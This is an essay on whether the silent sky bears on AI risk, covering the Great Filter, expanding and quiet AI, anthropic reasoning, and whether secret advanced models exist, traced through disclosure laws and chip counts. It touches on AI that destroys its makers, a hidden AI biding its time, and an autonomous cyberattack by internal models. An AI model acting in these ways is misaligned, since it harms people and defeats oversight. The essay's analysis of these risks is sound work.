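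Blaming AI for the silence has a more basic problem. Hanson pointed out in passing that the disaster ahead of us can't be an unfriendly superintelligence, "because that should be visible." Lewis developed this remark into a full argument in 2012, in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. The filter has to explain why nothing expands and lasts. An AI that kills its makers and then uses the resources of other stars does both, so it would have passed through the filter even though its makers had not.

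Lewis concludes that the common belief that the filter lies ahead of us conflicts with the equally common belief that an expanding AI is the main danger. If the filter lay ahead, many civilisations would have reached our stage, and if expanding AI were the main danger at that stage, we would see their AIs. So the more confident you are that an expanding AI is the main danger, the more you should think that the filter lies behind us and that few civilisations ever got this far.

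Garrett takes the lack of visible galactic civilisations as further evidence of a filter, but AI can be that filter only if it destroys itself as well as its makers. His formula implies that a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy about once a century. If that rate has held for four billion years, about as long as Dick thinks intelligence could have existed in the Galaxy, there have been around 40 million civilisations. If even one in a million had left behind an AI that spread, there would have been 40 such AIs, and any one of them would have had time to fill the Galaxy. Garrett also says that machines would be especially good at space travel.

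Bailey's account has the same difficulty. He expects almost any intelligent AI to seek resources and power, which gives us reason both to fear it and to expect to see it. He suggests that such AIs might travel through space and destroy any biological rivals that reveal themselves, which would explain why we hear from no biological civilisations. To explain why we don't see the AIs, he would have to add that they hide or use little energy, even though they seek resources.

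Readers of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the LessWrong version of Lewis's essay, gave a different reply, that an AI expanding at almost the speed of light would give us hardly any warning, as Ord's calculations imply. At 99.9% of light speed, an AI starting 100,000 light-years away would arrive only about 100 years after its first light. This explains why we don't see an AI on its way here, but not why none arrived during the past few billion years. One reader answered that if one had, nobody would be here to ask. That answer leads to arguments, such as Katja Grace's, that weight hypotheses by how many observers they contain.

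### Disasters that leave nothing behind

The better reply is that an AI disaster might not leave behind an AI that expands. In Garrett's nuclear war, the weapons destroy the computers along with the people. An AI might also kill its makers while it still depended on them to run the power stations and make the chips. Another LessWrong reader imagined an AI that didn't seek resources outside its own solar system, perhaps because it had found a way to give itself the maximum reward without doing anything. The accounts of quiet AI suggest other reasons an AI might not expand.

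These examples show that AI could be deadly without being visible, so an empty sky doesn't rule out every kind of AI disaster. But they don't show that AI is the Great Filter, which would require almost every one of Garrett's 40 million civilisations to suffer such a disaster. Even an AI that wanted only to protect its own reward would have a reason to keep backups around other stars. Ivliev argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and an industry that can run without people would not send out at least a few quiet probes. The disaster would therefore usually have to happen before machines could manage on their own, as it might in a war.

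Killing its makers may not be enough to make AI a late filter either. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson notes that it is much easier to imagine an event that kills all humans than one that kills all life on Earth, and that the Earth will probably remain habitable for another 1.5 billion years. That is roughly three times the half-billion years since complex animals became common in the fossil record. Another intelligent species could evolve in that time and build its own AI, and a late filter would have to stop that species too.

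### Do machines have to be conscious to spread?

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) describes a slow and peaceful way for a civilisation to end, in which people have fewer children as their societies become richer. Dougan forecasts that if the average settles at about 1.35 children per woman, the human population will fall to ten million around the year 2549 and to 10,000 around the year 3000. Other civilisations may have dwindled in the same way. They would presumably have relied more and more on machines as they shrank, so Dougan asks why we don't see those machines colonising the Galaxy.

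He answers that machines never become conscious, but remain tools and stop when nobody needs them. From this he infers that our own future machines will not become conscious either, because otherwise we would see machines colonising the universe.

This inference works only if conscious machines are much more likely to spread than unconscious ones. Dougan assumes this without argument, and it seems doubtful. Plants have spread over most of the Earth's land, apparently without being conscious. A self-replicating probe has to navigate, mine and copy itself, and it could be programmed to continue after its owners died. A conscious machine might prefer not to spread. If spreading depends on a machine's abilities and goals rather than on consciousness, the silence is equally likely whether or not machines are conscious, so it should not change our view of machine consciousness. At most, the silence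 is evidence against machines that spread on their own, and only if other civilisations existed to build them.

The population forecast is also vulnerable to exceptions. If a community of one million people kept growing by 1% a year while everyone else dwindled, it would number about 145 million after 500 years. Dougan would need to explain why no such community persists in any civilisation.

### Does the silence mean that AI is safe?

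*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Garrett's. It relies on two rules of thumb, that humanity is probably not unique and that long-running trends usually continue. If AI keeps improving until it takes over the Earth for its own purposes, it should eventually do something visible from far away, such as making a star suddenly dim. If this can happen here, it has probably happened in countless other places. We see no sign of it, so something probably stops the trend before it gets that far.

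The author notes that human energy use has already grown about ten-million-fold and would have to grow by another factor of between a thousand and ten trillion to be visible across space. The author expects growth to reach some limit before then. That limit could be self-destruction, but the essay gives "no good reason" to expect the usual story in which an AI takes over and keeps expanding.

*Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had made a similar argument. A rogue AI that colonised the universe would be as visible as its makers would have been had they done so themselves. Since we see neither, the post suggested that AI is less worrying than we think and that other dangers, especially those that come before AI, are more worrying.

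One reader of the 2026 essay replied that the silence is equally strong evidence against the existence of civilisations that survive AI, since they would also want to expand and we don't see them either. Someone who wanted to frighten people about AI could therefore argue that civilisations must be dying before they can expand, and that AI is probably killing them. The reader thought both arguments were unsound and the essay's deserved no weight at all. The reader found it more sensible to conclude that other star systems are less like ours than we had assumed.

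The essay's author agreed that we might be the only recognisable technological civilisation, but replied that if we are not, it would be oddly specific for an AI to destroy its makers and then happen to stop before anyone could see it. This is a fair point against the AI filter. It is much weaker evidence that we are safe, because the same reasoning makes it likely that no other civilisations are in view, in which case we can't learn anything about our AI from anyone else's.

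Another reader pointed out that AI could ruin the Earth long before it reached whatever limit stops civilisations from expanding. That seems right, because killing everyone on Earth would take far less energy than dimming a star. A limit between those two amounts of energy would keep the sky empty but would not protect us.

### Three hypotheses

An example with invented numbers shows what we can and can't learn from the silence. Suppose we consider three possibilities before looking at the sky and give each a probability. To keep the calculation simple, we assume we would certainly see an expanding AI.

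| Hypothesis | Probability before looking | Chance of an empty sky | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Civilisations are common, and their AI expands | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Civilisations are common, and their AI destroys them and stops | 0.2 | 1 | 0.29 |

The empty sky rules out expanding AI, so we divide the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.7. Both rise in the same proportion, as the probabilities of quiet AI and no AI did earlier, so the empty sky isn't evidence for one over the other.

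To use this to estimate our own risk, we have to say how dangerous AI is under each hypothesis. Suppose we think, for reasons unrelated to astronomy, that our AI has a 20% chance of destroying us if civilisations are rare. If AI always destroys the civilisation that built it and then doesn't expand, the chance is 100%. We still need to say how likely expanding AIs are to destroy their makers, since an AI could expand with its makers' approval or after killing them.

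| What expanding AIs do to their makers | Our risk before looking | Our risk after looking |
|---|---|---|
| Always destroy them | 60% | 43% |
| Destroy them half the time | 45% | 43% |
| Never destroy them | 30% | 43% |

An empty sky is therefore reassuring if you expected expanding AIs to be killers, but worrying if you expected them to be the successful partners of living civilisations. The 2026 essay emphasises the absence of killers, while the imaginary alarmist in the reader's reply emphasises the absence of partners.

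The final figure of 43% is high mainly because we gave a generous probability to AI that destroys and stops. We also assumed that this hypothesis makes an empty sky certain, which requires that there are no exceptions. With 1,000 civilisations and a 1% chance of an exception in each, the chance of an empty sky is again only about one in 23,000, and the probability of the destroy-and-stop hypothesis would fall from 20% to about 0.002%. We would then be almost certain that civilisations are rare, and our estimate of the risk would be 20%, the figure we chose for that case without looking at the sky.

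If we already thought that civilisations were very likely rare, the silence would change our estimate of the risk only a little. Suppose we gave rarity a 90% probability and divided the remaining 10% between the other two hypotheses in the same proportions as before. Our estimate of the risk would be between 22% and 28% before looking, depending on what expanding AIs do to their makers, and about 23% afterwards. Uncertainty about the origin of life makes a high starting probability for rarity reasonable, at least for our own Galaxy.

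If we are the only civilisation in view, we can't learn from the silent sky whether our own AI will be dangerous, because nobody else has tried building advanced AI where we could see the result. In Lewis's example, a planet has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would be empty, as it is now, whether the chance of surviving were one in ten or nine in ten.

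## Does our having survived to look distort the evidence?

A net with six-inch holes catches only fish longer than six inches, so the lack of small fish in the catch is no evidence that the pond has none. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) adapts this example from Bostrom. An observation selection effect is a similar distortion that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

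Our having survived may bias the search for expanding AI. If an AI had reached the Earth a hundred million years ago and turned the planet into machinery, humans would never have evolved. Every astronomer lives somewhere that no such AI has taken over, however common these AIs are. Seeing no sign of expanding AI may therefore be weaker evidence against it than it seems.

### How long we could see it coming

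Suppose an AI starts to expand at distance d from us and travels at speed v. Its first light takes a time d/c to get here, where c is the speed of light, and the AI itself takes d/v. We can see it coming for the difference between the two:

d/v − d/c = d(1/v − 1/c)

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning from 100,000 light-years | Warning from 1 billion light-years | If its first light has reached us, the chance that the AI has too |
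|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 1 billion years | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 111 million years | 73% |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 1 million years | 99.7% |

The third column ignores the expansion of the universe. The last column follows from a model in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020). At any moment, an AI's light has filled a sphere around its starting point, and the AI, expanding at speed v, has filled a smaller sphere whose radius is v/c times as large. The smaller sphere has (v/c)³ of the larger one's volume, so (v/c)³ is the chance that the AI has already taken over a random place its light has reached.

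If a civilisation expands at 0.999 of light speed, only three in every 1,000 places its light has reached are still free of it. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, describes a thin shell of light with the civilisation right behind it. We could detect the civilisation only while we were inside the shell. A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concluded that people who have not yet built an unfriendly AI should expect an empty sky whether or not intelligent life is common, so an empty sky is very weak evidence that intelligent life is rare.

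How much our survival distorts the evidence depends heavily on how fast AIs expand. If an AI expands at half the speed of light, it has not yet reached seven out of eight of the places from which it is visible, so an empty sky is much more informative than it would be at higher speeds.

### Why nobody came earlier

The researcher Carl Shulman replied that even expansion at almost the speed of light doesn't solve the puzzle. If intelligent life were common and expanded that fast, it would soon occupy most of the places where new civilisations could arise. Nearly all civilisations that saw an empty sky would then have arisen early in cosmic history, before those places were taken.

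Suppose AIs began expanding five billion years ago and the space they haven't occupied has halved every billion years since. If civilisations arise at a steady rate per unit of remaining space, only one in 31 of those that arose in that time did so in the last billion years. Without any expansion, it would have been one in five. Our late arrival would therefore count against this scenario by about six to one, even if we could never have seen the AIs coming.

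Shulman's reply is convincing. The reader conceded that our place in cosmic history was worrying, then asked whether we really are late.

### The case that humans are early

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that we appeared extremely early in the universe's history. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around those stars can support life, most of the universe's habitable time is still to come.

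Evolution makes the imbalance larger. Suppose evolution must complete n "hard steps", each of which usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable longer than 50 billion years.

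"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" suggests that we are early because new civilisations have a deadline. Loud civilisations, biological or machine, will soon fill the universe and prevent anyone else from arising in the space they control.

The first of the model's three parameters is the power n, the number of hard steps. When all the hard steps are completed in time, they take about equally long on average, and so does the time left over at the end. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, and the Earth will stay habitable for about 1.1 billion more. If a total of 5.4 billion years is divided into equal gaps, with one gap left over at the end, gaps of 0.4 billion years imply 12.5 hard steps and gaps of 1.1 billion years imply 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate and consider anything from three to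 twelve plausible.

It is harder to estimate how often loud civilisations start, because we have never seen one. Hanson and colleagues assume that today is a typical date for one to begin, because our descendants might found one within about ten million years. This assumption doesn't require that they do found one, just as you could estimate the strength of gravity on a strange planet from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

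The last parameter is the speed of expansion. In the model, loud civilisations control a third to a half of the universe at a typical starting date, so slow ones would fill patches of our sky much larger than the full Moon. We see no such patches, which is hard to reconcile with speeds below about a third of light speed. Hanson and colleagues settle on more than half of light speed.

With these values, loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If this is right, many expanding AIs may exist now without having affected us.

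### What the model implies about quiet civilisations

Hanson and colleagues assume that loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, so the number of quiet ones depends on how often this happens. With six hard steps, we should expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one. We should expect one to be active there now only if the ratio is above ten million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years.

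On this model, if one civilisation in 1,000 becomes loud, we should expect fewer than 0.1 others in the whole history of the Galaxy. Anyone who accepts the model and thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of spreading through space should therefore expect no quiet AI nearby.

In a review with the same title, Moore (2022) finds some consolation in this, because if we are early, many planets should have life still partway through the steps, and astronomers might find microbes even if they find no technology. That follows only if the hardest steps come late. If the origin of life is the hardest step, planets with life could be almost as rare as civilisations.

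Some of the model's assumptions are easy to question. Planets around small stars suffer from flares and may lose their atmospheres. If they were uninhabitable, we would be much less early. Hanson and colleagues answer that life could develop differently there, for instance on ocean-covered worlds. Ivliev accepts much of the framework but doubts that expansion has to be visible. The few small probes he describes would also leave most planets free for new civilisations, so they wouldn't create a deadline.

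The main weakness is the choice of whom to compare ourselves with. Aaronson points out that there would probably be trillions of times as many experiences inside the expanding civilisations as outside them, which makes it strange that ours are outside. Hanson takes it as given that we are human-like and explains the rest from there. But if we may leave out everyone inside the expanding civilisations, it isn't obvious why we must include everyone who might live around a small star in a trillion years. Without them, we would not be early, so there would be no earliness for the deadline to explain.

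Olum had raised a related problem in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*. If some civilisations grow to fill galaxies, nearly all observers belong to large ones, so a random observer should expect to belong to one. Ours is not that large, so either almost no civilisation grows to that size or something is wrong with reasoning as if we were random observers.

### Two ways to count observers

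Philosophers have two main rules for this kind of reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers in the world you live in, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you treat a world as more probable in proportion to the number of observers in it who might be you, for all you know.

The following example shows the difference. Xu credits it to John Leslie and Bostrom in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and know all this.

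| Rule | Chance of tails before you see your room number | Chance of tails if your room is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 50% | 1% |
| Self-indication | 99% | 50% |

With self-sampling, you learn nothing about the coin from waking up, since somebody wakes up either way. You are certain to get a low room number after heads but have only a 1% chance of getting one after tails, so seeing one makes you nearly sure of heads. With self-indication, you start out nearly sure of tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number then exactly cancels the advantage tails had.

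Both rules have strange consequences. If you replace the room numbers with birth order, self-sampling gives the doomsday argument. Suppose there will be either a billion or a trillion humans in total, with equal probability. According to *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, finding yourself among the first billion then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to one, so you should expect humanity to end soon. Self-indication avoids this, but it implies that a theory with a trillion times as many observers as its rival is a trillion times as likely, and that physicists don't need an experiment to choose between them.

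Hanson and colleagues' puzzle about our earliness also depends on self-sampling. With self-indication, more civilisations in the distant future don't make it surprising that we live now, just as more rooms don't make a low room number surprising. So someone who uses self-indication doesn't need a deadline to explain our earliness, though loud civilisations might still exist. Olson notes that predictions based on self-indication depend much less on how the appearance of life varies over cosmic time.

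### Is the filter ahead of us?

*SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) uses self-indication to argue that much of the Great Filter lies ahead. If the early steps are easy, more civilisations reach our stage, so there are more observers who might be us. But we see no sign of other civilisations, so something must stop them after they reach our stage.

Consider two possible worlds, each with exactly one civilisation that expands. In the first, an early filter lets only one civilisation reach our stage. In the second, 1,000 civilisations reach our stage and a late filter stops 999 of them. Suppose we start out 99% confident in the early filter, and that the civilisation that expands eventually has 1,000 times as many observers as a civilisation at our stage.

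| Rule | Probability of the late filter |
|---|---|
| Before counting observers | 1% |
| Self-indication | 91% |
| Self-sampling from all observers | 83% |
| Self-sampling from observers at our stage only | 1% |

Self-indication multiplies the odds of the late filter by 1,000. Self-sampling from everyone gives a similar answer because half of all observers in the second world are at our stage, compared with about one in 1,000 in the first. Grace explains why the results agree in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. The two rules give different results when only the number of people unlike us varies, as in the doomsday argument, but they shift the odds in the same direction when the number of people like us varies too. The last row shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Grace acknowledges in her thesis abstract, quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), that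 self-sampling gives different results with some parameters.

As Lewis argued, an AI that kills its makers and then expands can't be the filter. This holds even if the AI travels too fast for us to see, since it would still leave fewer planets where people like us could arise. Grace's argument therefore raises the probability of other endings, such as a war that destroys the computers too, or a civilisation that lives on quietly at home with its AI. It multiplies the odds of both by the same factor, so we can't use it to decide which to expect.

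Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, turned the argument into formulas. Let q be the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand, and v the highest practical speed of expansion. If we are very unsure how often civilisations arise, then under self-indication we should divide our prior probability for each value of q by q, and for each value of v by v³. Someone who initially thought speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 of light speed equally likely should then favour the slower one by 729 to one, because slower expansion leaves much more room for civilisations like ours.

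A search of the sky can undo the shift towards slow expansion. In Olson's model, someone who uses self-indication should expect to see at least one expanding civilisation with probability 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. This probability is 99.9% at a speed of 0.1 and 27% at 0.9. A perfect survey that found nothing would therefore multiply the probability of each speed by v³ and exactly cancel the shift. If Hanson and colleagues are right that we would already have noticed any such civilisation, self-indication gives us no reason to expect slow travel. The shift in q would remain until humanity developed the technology to expand.

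*SIA won't doom you*, by an early critic who had at first accepted Grace's argument, objects that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and any argument about a filter depends on how long civilisations have had to get through it. This is a fair criticism of the simplest version, but Olson and Ord include our date in their model and still get the shift towards a low q.

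Xu's objection, developed from interviews with Shulman, is more serious. A civilisation that expanded could run enormous numbers of computer simulations of people in our apparent situation. If self-indication favours worlds with more people like us, it favours worlds with these simulations far more than worlds where many civilisations reach our stage and die. In Xu's example, an expanding civilisation produces a trillion times as many such people, so self-indication would favour its world over one with a late filter by a trillion to one. We should then conclude that we are probably in a simulation, and we would learn little about where the filter lies outside it.

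The late filter follows from self-indication only if we can rule out such simulations with extreme confidence. Xu doesn't endorse self-indication, and this result is a good reason to be wary of it. A rule that can turn a tiny doubt about simulations into near certainty shouldn't much influence how dangerous we think AI is.

### Does survival hide past danger?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records make us underestimate how often potentially deadly disasters happen, because nobody can look back on a history in which everyone died. Those unseen histories make up the anthropic shadow.

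In their example, there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Of 100 planets, 50 have no eruption and five survive one. Scientists on the 55 surviving planets would on average find an eruption in one period out of 11, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) makes a similar point about disasters that destroy whole planets, since observers can only find that their own species has survived so far.

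Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose our records show one eruption in 11 periods, and the chance of surviving each eruption is still one in ten. We can then compare the true rate in the example with a rate that matches the records.

| | Eruptions in 1 of 2 periods | Eruptions in 1 of 11 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
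| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record this mild favours the higher rate by about four to one. But survival itself favours the lower rate by about 280 to one. Together they favour the lower rate by about 72 to one, so the record is a reasonable guide.

The fishing net analogy is misleading here because we assume the net's holes are unrelated to the fish in the pond. Thomas asks us to imagine that somebody designed the net to catch every fish there. Its wide holes would then be evidence that the pond has no small fish. Our existence is like this second net because whether we exist depends on how dangerous the past was.

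Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and was never in danger herself. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, whereas we could not. But she has the same records as we do, and Thomas sees no reason why her conclusions should differ from ours.

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies both counting rules to the Cold War. Suppose such a war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and we initially think the two equally likely. The chances of surviving are 1% and 90%. Under either rule, being alive after the war favours the lower risk by 90 to one. The rules agree because every world that still fits the evidence has the same number of people.

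One way to bring the shadow back is to suppose that the universe has so many planets that somebody survives even if the risk is high, and to use self-sampling with a reference class that contains only survivors. Everyone in the reference class then finds that they survived, whatever the risk was, so survival is no evidence about the risk. This is consistent, but the reference class is hard to justify. Someone who was alive before the war and thought the two risks equally likely would have learned something by living through it, and they shouldn't have to disregard that evidence because they are now a survivor.

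### A deadly AI on Earth

The anthropic shadow doesn't fully explain why we see no deadly AI on Earth. Some people suggest that we see none only because we would be dead if there were one. No living person will ever find that an AI has killed everyone, but this doesn't explain why anyone is alive.

Suppose the chance of AI killing everyone was either 50% in each of the past ten years or 1% in each. We would have had about a 0.1% chance of surviving all ten years in the first case and a 90% chance in the second. Our survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 900 to one. By Thomas's argument, we should accept that evidence just as a Martian would.

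But our survival is evidence only about the dangers we have already faced. If an AI becomes deadly only at a level of ability that nobody has reached, we would have survived until now no matter how deadly that level is. We would also have survived until now if an AI could kill us but was waiting for a better opportunity. In the terms we used for searches, the detection probability is zero, so surviving this long doesn't make either danger less likely.

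*Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* applies the anthropic shadow to the future. It argues that if advanced AI would otherwise kill us, anyone alive later probably lives in a history where something delayed it. It therefore warns of a catastrophe before the early 2030s that would delay advanced AI by years or decades without killing everyone, such as an AI-assisted bioterror attack or a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

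Suppose there is a 5% chance of a war that prevents the AI, and that without a war the AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone. If people survive in every future where the AI doesn't kill them, the war happened in about 34% of the futures that contain survivors. But we don't yet know that we will be among the survivors, so we should still put the chance of a war at 5% and the chance that the AI kills everyone at about 86%.

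## Could an advanced AI already exist on Earth without our knowing?

An AI on Earth should be much easier to find than one near another star. It needs chips, electricity and a building, and it probably belongs to somebody who wants results from it. Whether we would notice it depends on who has it and how much hardware it uses.

In 2024, a post on LessWrong adapted Fermi's question and asked "Where are the AGIs?" AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly the same thing as advanced AI. The writer thought that computers were probably powerful enough already. Watson, the machine that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could probably have run an AGI, and the supercomputer Frontier could probably simulate a human brain directly. The post offered five explanations for why we see none:

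1. Nobody has managed to program one yet.
2. One exists but is hiding.
3. Something is preventing people from building one.
4. AGI is almost always deadly, so nobody lives to observe it.
5. Computers are not powerful enough after all.

One reader replied that nobody had built an advanced AI yet, and that a secret success was very unlikely. The latest big breakthrough was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its inventors had published it. A secret group would have needed a similar breakthrough, a lot of computing power and many scarce experts. The reader thought this was nearly impossible at the time, but expected it to become possible later.

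Much of this exchange is now out of date. A shortage of computing power is no longer a convincing explanation, since Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million. If something is preventing people from building an AGI, it has let them get remarkably far. It is also less obvious that nobody has built one. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers by a model it had not released, and whether such a model counts as an AGI depends on how good it is at everything else. (The idea that AGI is deadly still fails to explain why anyone is alive.)

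The reader who argued against secrecy assumed that a secret project would have to compete with the leading companies for chips and experts, and didn't consider that those companies might keep their own best models to themselves, as they now do. The argument still gives some reason to doubt that anyone else is running a secret project.

### Three claims

People who say that an advanced AI may already exist in secret could mean any of three things:

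- A company has a stronger model than the public knows about.
- A state has built one in a secret programme.
- A system exists that no human knows about.

Our chance of detecting a hidden AI depends on who, if anyone, knows about it. A company usually wants to sell its model, so we will probably hear about it within a year, but we could easily not have heard yet. A state may never want to announce its system, so we depend on physical traces and on people who talk. If no human knows about a system, we could learn of it only from its traces or effects.

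### Models that companies have not announced

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists. He expected this delay to grow as companies got closer to AGI, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and government intervention, and because fewer employees would need to know once AI did more of the research. He acknowledged that secrecy might fail if an AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

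Even a short gap between building a model and announcing it makes it likely that somebody has an unannounced model. Suppose four companies each build a clearly stronger model once a year, at unrelated times.

| Gap before the announcement | Chance that a given company has an unannounced model today | Chance that at least one of the four does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 68% |
| 6 months | 50% | 94% |
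| 9 months | 75% | 99.6% |

Some of these models would only catch up with a rival's public model, so it is less likely that one is better than everything the public knows about. Still, we can think this is probably true at any given time without any sign of a particular model.

The record fits Kokotajlo's guess fairly well. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Anthropic's staff likewise used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before their release in 2026. A company can also announce a model long before releasing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos, including a big jump in hacking ability, while the model was still unreleased.

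In other cases, a model's results reach the public before the model does. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model" that the company was still preparing for release. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that there were 722 papers.

OpenAI said where the papers came from, but suppose they had appeared anonymously. Many of the proofs were written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them, but checking a proof wouldn't reveal who had found it. A group of mathematicians would be unlikely to produce hundreds of new results at once. If the public models of the day couldn't have done so either, an unreleased model would be the best explanation. If we had thought there was an even chance that such a model existed, and that the papers were 100 times as likely to appear if it did,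 seeing them would raise the probability to about 99%. Astronomers similarly infer an unseen planet from the wobble of its star.

This evidence can be strong even when a model leaves almost no physical trace. Nobody watching OpenAI's data centres from outside would have noticed the computing behind these results. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Counting each paper as one result, that is about 2,200 hours in total, not including failed attempts.

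Outsiders sometimes see an effect before they learn its cause. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face reported an autonomous cyberattack days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

These examples don't tell us how many models remain unknown, since we hear only about those that do something noticeable or that a company chooses to mention. Outside testing doesn't tell us either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These cover only public models, so however good the tests are, they can't find a stronger model that a company hasn't released.

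An unreleased model of this kind still affects us indirectly, because companies use their internal models to build the next ones. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic estimated Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average. People may soon use such a model's successor without ever having heard of the model itself.

### What companies have to disclose

New laws make it harder to keep a model secret from officials, but not much harder to keep it from the public. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a report on such a model by the time it makes the model available to others, so a model that never leaves the company doesn't need one.

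The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so officials could know about a powerful model for months before the public did.

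New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It has a similar requirement, and the summaries go to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to another law firm, Davis Polk. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to put California's SB 53 into practice, says that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in both states.

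It is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo sets out arguments on both sides, including an exception for scientific research whose scope is hard to determine. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does ask developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models.

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what information about internal models companies should disclose. They want companies to explain how their internal models differ from the public ones and how long the models work without human direction. They also suggest reporting scores on tests of AI research ability at least every 90 days. Companies could give the more sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders, so the public would learn less than officials.

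Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) goes further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposing that the model be public for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. That would prevent a company from building several generations in secret, each with the help of the last. It would do less about a model that a company kept for other purposes, such as trading or mathematics.

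### The traces of a secret state programme

We would learn little about a government's own AI from these laws. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk even excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. We would have to look for the resources a secret state programme uses in order to find it.

Chips are a good place to start because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Aaron Scher and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

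The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. That would be enough for several very large data centres, but most of these chips probably belong to ordinary buyers whom nobody has traced.

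Buildings and electricity use can show where chips are. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, roughly what 8,000 American homes use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers start looking for data centres with news reports and satellite images, then use permits and company documents to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

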